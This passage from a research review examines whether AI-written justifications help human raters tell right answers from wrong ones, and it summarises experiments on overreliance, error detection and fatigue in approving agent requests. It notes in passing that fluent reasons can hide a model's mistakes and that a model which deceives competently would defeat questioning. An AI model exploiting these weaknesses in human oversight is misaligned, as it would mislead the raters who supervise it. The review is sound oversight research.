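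A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justifications improved the verdicts, though. The baseline verdicts can come from someone else, and an expert who never read the reasons could correct all of that person's mistakes and score 1. The two raters need to be about equally capable for the score to be good evidence about the effect of the reasons. The average can also hide a change in how readily a rater approves answers, because a rater who approves more readily gains as much on right answers as they lose on wrong ones.

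### Nineteen students and three stand-ins

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on a model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. The students had all passed a screening test in which they judged other AI solutions and located the errors. Each judged eight problems from the answer alone and eight with the justification. They had up to four minutes per problem, could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more if they were more accurate.

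The students were 83.6% accurate when they saw only the answer and 80.9% accurate when they also saw the justification. With 152 judgements of each kind, that is 127 correct verdicts against 123, a difference that could easily be luck, so it is not good evidence that the justifications did harm. The study does show that they gave these students no large benefit. But the students could evidently check most of the answers themselves, so they are poor representatives of a rater who has to depend on the reasons.

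All the other results come from three small language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) used in place of people. When these models judged the same 40 problems instantly from the answer alone, their accuracy averaged 55%, and they agreed with the students hardly more often than chance. When they could reason first, their accuracy rose to 85%. It was also about 85% when they saw the justification and answered immediately. Zhu and colleagues used the reasoned verdicts as the baseline and the instant verdicts for answers with justifications, because these most closely resembled the students' judgements.

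They describe the agreement between the students and the models as high. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.48 for bare answers and 0.50 for answers with justifications. This seems less impressive given that two raters who are each right about 85% of the time will often agree simply because both are right. If the students and the models had made their mistakes independently, kappa on a balanced set would have been roughly 0.47 without justifications and 0.43 with them.

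So the agreement is hardly evidence that the models make the same mistakes as people. A stand-in for human raters has to make the same mistakes here, because the score depends on which bad arguments fool the rater. The comparison also involved only maths, while much of what follows concerns factual questions. It seems best to treat the remaining results as findings about three language models and as guesses about people.

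### Do better models give reasons that are easier to check?

To see what training does, Zhu and colleagues tested two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, at four stages: the base model, after training on example replies, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the final release. On grade-school arithmetic, Tulu's accuracy rose from 32% to 66%, then 82%, then 88%. Its v_bal rose from 0.74 to 0.85, dipped to 0.82 after preference training, and ended at 0.84.

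Zhu and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't consistently make justifications more verifiable. But in their figures, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the base model to the final release, for both models and on all four sets of questions. Most of the gain came from training on example replies.

The preference stage is more worrying because, after it, the LLM raters got worse at rejecting wrong answers that the baseline had caught, for both models and on every set of questions. They also got better at approving right answers that the baseline had rejected. It looks as if the raters had lowered their criterion and become readier to approve whatever the model wrote. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the reasons for wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the error. This is plausible, but if a model makes fewer errors, those that remain may also be the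 hardest to spot. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

They then compared seven models on five sets of questions, and the more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal scores. On grade-school arithmetic, OLMo 2 was 75% accurate with a v_bal of 0.76, while DeepSeek-V3 was 96% accurate with a v_bal of 0.57. Raters who saw DeepSeek-V3's justification for a wrong answer rejected the answer only 26% of the time when the baseline had rejected it, and 7% of the time when the baseline had accepted it.

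One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was 90% accurate on competition maths and had the highest v_bal of the seven models there, 0.83. Question difficulty also confounds the comparison, because a strong model's mistakes come mostly from hard questions, where a small rater would struggle whatever reasons the model gave. Half of each score depends on wrong answers, and only 1.5% of DeepSeek-V3's answers on competition maths were wrong. Part of the drop from the baseline may also come from the procedure, because the raters could reason before judging a bare answer but not before judging one with a justification.

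### What made errors easier to spot

Tidier writing didn't help much. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language, without changing the answer. On grade-school arithmetic, all three styles lowered v_bal for every model tested, by up to 0.08. Making a model's least confident replies sound less certain typically raised v_bal by less than 0.02, and making every reply sound uncertain usually raised it at least as much. So the models' confidence was apparently a poor guide to where they had gone wrong.

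Two repairs did work, and both put new information into the justification. For maths, a model compared the reply with several other attempts at the same problem, noted where they differed, and rewrote the justification to point out the doubtful steps. This method, reflect-and-rephrase, raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of maths problems. On factual questions it was unreliable and once lowered v_bal by 0.07. Comparing several attempts will often expose a slip in a calculation, but a model that has learned a false fact may well repeat it every time.

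For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method called oracle-rephrase. A model split the justification into separate claims, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each one. The rewritten text included a note beside every claim that was false or that the checker couldn't verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. On one set of academic questions, raters caught 51% of the Llama 3.1 errors that the baseline missed, up from 29% without the notes.

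It is less clear that the notes improved anyone's judgement of the reasons. A rater who reads "this claim is incorrect" can reject the answer without thinking about the argument, deferring to the checker instead of the first model. That may be better when the checker is more reliable, but v_bal rises either way. Only the LLM raters judged the rewritten justifications, so how people would respond to the notes is still unknown.

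## Do AI justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

On the evidence so far, AI justifications usually don't help people much in telling right answers from wrong ones. People who see an AI's answer with its reasons mostly do better than people working alone, but they could get most of that improvement from the answer alone. The reasons tend to make people more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong. The clearest exception is an experiment with logic questions, where people who read the model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes.

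### More agreement, right or wrong

Early studies of AI explanations were less encouraging than they looked. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations had improved people's decisions only in studies where the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI. In those studies, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it told them nothing about the question.

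Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants on three sets of tasks. The AI's help improved people's results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations only made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the same effect in 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and had an incentive to get them right. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If these effects held at every level of AI accuracy, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, without making the students any better at telling good advice from bad.

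An experiment on fact-checking shows how much an overall score can leave out. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true, and half of them were. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants had no help, some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and some read an explanation from ChatGPT, which had used the same passages and was right about 78% of the claims.

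People with no help got 59% of the claims right. Those who read ChatGPT's explanation got 74% right and took about a minute per claim, while those who read the passages got 73% right and took two and a half minutes. Overall, the explanations gave about the same accuracy as the passages in less than half the time, but the results look different when split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Average of the two |
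|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |

The last column is a rough estimate of what each group would have scored if ChatGPT had been right half the time. The people who read its explanations scored above 50%, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they did worse on this measure than people who read the passages, and when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help at all. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT.

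Each group had only 16 people. Nobody saw ChatGPT's verdict of "true" or "false" without its explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the explanation and how much from the verdict.

The meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests that supervising a strong model is particularly difficult for a rater. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain on creating content, and rating an answer is a decision. But the overall loss did not appear among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not apply to newer systems.

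### Hearing both sides and doing research

Showing people the case against an AI's answer might keep them from following it too readily. Si and colleagues tried this by having ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim. People followed wrong explanations less often, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

Recchia and colleagues tested a similar remedy with 192 people, who each discussed four questions on law, medicine and Lojban with GPT-3.5. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone got 75%. Neither group beat that score, and the people who hadn't read the arguments did significantly worse.

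The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% confident with them. In their 2025 preprint, Recchia and colleagues also report that people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no corresponding loss on the questions it got right. The version published in 2026 omits this result. The result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. It is consistent with the lack of a clear overall gain, because each person saw only one question that the model got wrong.

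Some participants did catch errors by questioning the model. People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases they had some luck, because the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of all the model's errors, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. But this approach depends on the model being inconsistent, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail with a model that deceives competently or holds a false belief consistently.

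Their main experiment gave people much more time, and also access to the web. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they estimated how likely each of two answers was, then estimated again after reading GPT-4's answer and reasons. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. As in the first experiment, they knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

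The people with the list got 73% right and the others got 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. There was no such difference among the 39 who came later, who also earned $15 for each correct answer. The quality of the lists was part of the problem. For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

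The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is correct, especially when the answer comes from a model that is usually right. The mistake may be giving that evidence too much weight. Someone who can't read Lojban could easily search for 20 minutes and miss an error that a speaker would see at once.

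A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Their scores varied far more than those of the people who had GPT-4's help. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. The AI's answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones, bringing both closer to the model's own 75%. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters didn't assign people to this group at random.

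### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) looked at which features of an explanation make people confident in an answer. Their 301 participants, all in the United States, read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

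The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer and which users don't normally see. They wanted to know whether people's estimates matched the model's real accuracy as closely as its internal confidence did, and whether people could separate right answers from wrong ones as well as that confidence could.

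People did worse in both respects, and they overestimated how often the models were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The choice of questions may partly explain why people overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised people's confidence.

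Steyvers and colleagues found that when an explanation's opening words reflected how sure the model was, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found little benefit from softening a model's least confident replies, but they used language models instead of human raters.

The improvement came from telling people how confident the model was, so it doesn't show that they got better at weighing its arguments. It also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If a model is confident in a false claim, an accurate report of its confidence will mislead the reader.

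### What the reasons add to the answer

Most of these experiments gave people an answer and its reasons together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed the answer first and the explanation afterward. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 puzzles each, in which the students had to work out which of eight pictures completed a grid of shapes. The students chose an answer alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture most affected the answer of DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

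Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, did not rise (3.66 before, 3.61 after). Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy fell slightly, to 48.8%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. With so few students, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

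A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups, one of which had no AI help. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles. For the groups with AI help, the researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them. So there was again no sign that adding an explanation helped more than giving the AI's answer alone.

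When the AI was wrong, students who read a written explanation rejected its answer and chose the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. This difference does not by itself show that fluent explanations hide errors that the probabilities would expose.

But this is weak evidence. Each group had 20 students who each saw four AI errors, so the percentages represent 13 and 30 corrected errors out of 80. Cohen and colleagues tested for differences among all four kinds of AI help, not between these two in particular, and got p = .055. If all four kinds worked equally well, differences this large would turn up about 5.5% of the time, just over the usual 5% threshold. The two groups also saw different models' mistakes, because the explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet.

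The measure also sets a higher standard than a rater would have to meet. To count as having corrected an error, a student had to pick the right picture out of eight. A student who saw that the AI was wrong but chose another wrong picture did not count, even though seeing the error would be enough for a rater who only has to approve or reject an answer.

### When explanations did help

Cohen and colleagues got very different results from a third experiment, which used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups, and each student answered ten questions with help from GPT-5. The researchers again chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw explanations written by human experts instead of GPT-5's own.

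| What students saw | Correct AI answers they followed | AI errors they corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With GPT-5's explanations, students followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors. The explanations apparently did more than make students agree with the model, since that alone would have led them to correct fewer errors. These students were also the only ones to beat the 60% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

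The advantage in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant against every other group. The advantage in correcting errors is less certain (38 out of 80 corrected, against 22 out of 80 for students who saw only the answer). The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one set may be a copying mistake. Each student also saw only four wrong answers, and a different four might have been harder to catch.

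One likely reason for the success is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. If an explanation misstates a premise, the reader can look back and see the mistake. Bowman and colleagues' participants, who answered questions about a story with an AI's help, could also check the story, though only for five minutes. The passages in the fact-checking experiment gave people a similar way to check. Answers to the questions about surgery and Lojban were harder to check because most of what participants needed to know wasn't in front of them.

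But the visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, so having the evidence in view isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is harder to use when the reader has to translate it into shapes and positions, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. Explanations may also be unnecessary when people can already check the answer, which might be why the maths students in Zhu and colleagues' study did no better with reasons than without them.

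Explanations therefore seem most likely to help people who can check the reasons against something in front of them but couldn't easily have found the answer alone. This is a guess based on a few experiments. The two tasks in Cohen and colleagues' work differed in several ways at once, including the models, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities. In the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which could warn a student that it was unsure. On the LSAT questions, GPT-5 was often highly confident when it was wrong.

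### Confidence and accuracy

The studies agree most closely that people's confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. An explanation, a longer explanation and 20 minutes of research each had this effect in at least one experiment. But confidence isn't always misleading. On the LSAT questions, the students who read GPT-5's explanations gave the highest ratings for trust and understanding and were also the most accurate.

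People's confidence before they see the AI's answer also affects whether they follow it. In the first visual puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they had rated their own confidence at 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when they had rated it at 5. People benefit from keeping their first answer only if it was better than the AI's.

The results for accuracy vary more from task to task.

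| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's answer only | People with its answer and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, factual claims | 59% | 78% | not tested | 74% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 55% | 75% | not tested | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 75% | not tested | 74% |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles (100 students) | 25% | 60% | no significant difference from the next column | 57% |
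| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | not tested | 60% | 48.5% | 72.5% |

People were much more accurate with an AI's help than alone in three of the four experiments that allow the comparison. In the fourth, people working alone could spend 20 minutes researching each question, and the AI's help made almost no difference. People given the AI's reasons did better than the AI itself only on the LSAT questions.

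## When does human evaluation of AI reasons fail?

People are most likely to misjudge AI reasons when checking them takes more effort than it seems worth. They also miss errors when the layout draws their attention elsewhere, when they let the AI's answer replace their own knowledge or doubts, and when there is too much to read.

### When the reasons are hard to check

The LSAT result fits Fok and Weld's argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer.

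Suppose an AI says that a maze can be solved. Without an explanation, a person can trust the AI, ignore it, or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than finding a path, so they can accept the correct answers and spend their time on the mazes the AI got wrong. The person and the AI together may then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

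Most explanations don't help people check an answer the way the drawn path does. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it. The review opens with praise for the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can't tell from the highlights whether the label is right and has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was meant to save. Highlighting does work well when someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI marks the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm.

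Reasons for one answer may also give people little information about the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine asking an AI which of a maze's three exits is closest to the start. A path to one exit doesn't settle this, because another exit may be closer. They predict that the explanation would help only if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, the reasons given for a clot in the swollen calf may not rule out a ruptured cyst.

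Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the studies had come out, and some of their decisions look debatable. Two of the studies offered written reasons for answers about long texts. Fok and Weld class the reasons as verifiable in Bowman and colleagues' study, which succeeded, and as unverifiable in the other, which failed. The difference may be that participants in Bowman's study could question the AI. Fok and Weld also class the reasons in Bansal and colleagues'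 logic task as unverifiable, but Cohen and colleagues' students later did much better on logic questions when they saw GPT-5's reasons. Whether people can check an explanation probably depends as much on its quality and the reader as on the subject. Fok and Weld themselves describe verifiability as a matter of degree.

People can't verify some answers, however good the explanation is. For example, nobody can verify today whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Spotting a bad reason doesn't always help either, because the answer may still be right. The rater must then either risk rejecting a correct answer or work the problem out from scratch.

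### When people bother to check

People may choose not to check an explanation even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that people weigh effort and risk against benefits, perhaps without noticing. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. On this view, people should check more often when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when a correct answer is worth more to them. If reading the explanation takes as much work as the task itself, adding it shouldn't change much.

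The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall. In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's choice alone or its choice with the path drawn on the maze. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the path, and their overall accuracy rose.

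The format of the path also mattered. When the researchers described it in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. The words gave the same route as the drawing, but readers had to trace it themselves. This supports Cohen and colleagues' account of why written explanations didn't help with picture puzzles.

In the most obvious version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people saw this version, and the blue line was almost a label marking the AI's mistake, much like the notes Zhu and colleagues added to false claims.

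Higher pay also led people to accept fewer wrong exits in a further experiment, where 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right.

These experiments are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable. But mazes are unusually easy to check. They require no expertise, and every wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall, so anyone who checked carefully would find the fault. A non-expert may not be able to see any comparable fault in an AI's reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

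Another approach is to make people slow down, for example by having them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in earlier work this led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. That looks more like general caution than better judgement. People also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so developers who choose a design by asking users what they like could easily pick the wrong one.

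### When the layout hides the error

The maze results suggest that the same reasoning can be easy or hard to check depending on how it is presented. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) looked for this effect in written reasoning. They recruited 50 people through class announcements at their institution and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats.

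The six formats were a direct answer, ordinary step-by-step text, step-by-step text with a score showing how much five attempts agreed, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, and a general template applied to the problem. The researchers kept only 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants said whether each solution contained an error and, if so, in which step.

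| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step text with agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

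People located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms in plain step-by-step text. They did much worse with plans, although more people preferred plans than any other format. Lim and colleagues suggest that added structure can obscure errors or misdirect attention. For example, a rater who has read a sensible plan might check that each step follows the plan but forget to check that it is correct. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

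People located nearly as many errors in the series of smaller questions as in the plain text, so the results don't show that structure in general hides errors. The differences in false alarms are also uncertain. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the rates probably represent about five false alarms in 26 for plans and two in 26 for plain text. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. The formats came from different prompts, so they may have differed in length and wording as well as structure.

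Another limitation is that participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could find an error by noticing that one version gave a different figure from the others. A rater with a single solution couldn't make that comparison and may therefore miss more errors than these participants did.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that served them badly, but the evidence for this is weak. Plans beat plain text in overall preference by 13 votes to 11. Participants most often chose plain text as the format that made errors easiest to detect. For locating errors, they most often chose the series of smaller questions, which was the second-best format for that purpose. They seem to have had a fair idea of what helped them, except that some liked plans too much. Still, a developer choosing a format for raters would do better to plant errors and count how many the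 raters find than to ask which format they like.

### When the AI's answer displaces what people know

Raters sometimes know something relevant that the AI doesn't. For example, a nurse who has met the patient with the swollen calf might remember a detail that isn't in the message. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people keep using such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning.

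In their experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company should hire. For the first 20 candidates, they saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit. The formula that determined the correct decisions gave personality fit more weight than either of the other ratings. The AI never had the personality rating, and the researchers told participants this. Participants made one decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and another afterwards, and they earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

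When people had the personality rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. The reasoning ignored the rating, which was the most important fact about the candidate, so it gave people no good reason to set it aside. Having the rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points among those who saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw extensive reasoning.

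The difference in these gains probably overstates how much seeing the AI's reasoning kept people from using their own knowledge. The reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI knew as much as they did, so they had less room to improve in the second. Their higher agreement with the AI is better evidence of the effect. The effect was fairly small, and people in every group still benefited a lot from what they knew.

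But the effect is worrying because it appeared even though the experiment included several obvious remedies. People knew exactly what the AI was missing, committed to their own view first, and had money at stake. Shortening the reasoning made little difference.

### When the AI's answer displaces doubt

An AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong.

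In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people without AI declined 35% of the time, while people who were shown the AI's answer without asking for it declined 1% of the time.

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. Some of the people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than just using it to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants who weren't paid for accuracy rated theirs at about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

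Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was so bad, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging someone's reliance on an AI by the outcome and judging it by the strategy. Judged by strategy, it is reasonable to follow an adviser who is more likely than you to be right, even if the adviser turns out to be wrong. Someone who couldn't remember the turtle and assumed that an AI would know about films may have behaved sensibly, but it is harder to defend someone who remembered the right colour and dropped it.

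The experiments show what happens when people unknowingly get bad advice, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Newer models answered many of the same questions correctly. The researchers also didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. The AI's replies were brief, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on long or elaborate reasons.

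If raters admit that they can't judge an answer, a developer can send it to an expert. But raters can't express this doubt in a pairwise comparison that requires a choice, and adding a "can't tell" option wouldn't help if the AI's answer had already made them feel sure.

### Following a wrong answer that is easy to check

People sometimes follow bad advice even when they could check it quickly. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

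In one study, participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one. They used it on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The effect was stronger among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

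Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone how much scrutiny people gave it, since someone could check an answer and still miss the error. But if the puzzles were about as easy to check as the bat-and-ball puzzle, the results suggest that making reasons easy to check isn't enough, and that people also need some cause to suspect the answer might be wrong.

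### Does paying people for accuracy help?

Paying people for accuracy usually improves results, but it doesn't solve the problem. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing if they declined to answer. In the version that reminded people of this rule before every question, those with access to AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%.

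Paid participants still did worse with the AI than without it. On these figures, those with AI got about 76% of the questions wrong, so under the payment rule they would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI declined far more often and would have lost about 3 cents. Shaw and Nave also tried paying people for each correct answer and telling them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This improved results overall, but wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered accuracy.

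Paying people can make them try harder, but it doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt. Effort can't help someone remember a detail they never noticed, such as the colour of a turtle, so payment probably works best when people can find the mistake by trying harder, as they could in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes.

### When there is too much to read

Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged fewer than four steps, while a reasoning trace from a current model may have more than a hundred. Even with these short solutions, participants agreed only slightly about which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

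In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to read a trace that contained errors, find the faulty steps and work out what had caused them. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't trace the conclusions back to their premises, because the model branched off, corrected itself or revised earlier steps. Some resorted to web searches to check individual claims.

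The users also read different parts of the trace. One first checked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked for the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. Each approach seems sensible for a long text but could miss an error elsewhere in it.

This online survey is thin evidence that long traces make people less accurate. It asked nine people aged 21 to 31 what they found difficult, but didn't measure how many errors they missed. They were very familiar with these models, though, so ordinary raters would probably struggle at least as much. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length may also make a weak answer look better.

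Shortening the reasoning trace may not solve the problem. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues point out that existing chatbots often summarise or hide the intermediate steps, which removes context that readers need to check them. Even a careful reader can't find a faulty step that the summary leaves out. In the hiring experiment, people who saw brief reasoning agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw extensive reasoning.

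Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that automatically looks for errors in an AI's reasoning and maps how the steps depend on one another. They report that it helped 16 people understand reasoning traces and find faulty steps. To avoid missing factual errors, the tool flags any claim for which it finds conflicting evidence or no evidence. It inevitably flags some true claims too, which the user then has to sort from the false ones.

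### When there is too much to approve

People who supervise AI agents face a version of this problem. Each permission request is short, but an agent may make hundreds of them. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people would probably read less carefully after a long run of harmless requests, because the next check seems unlikely to find anything. Tiredness would also make each check feel like more effort.

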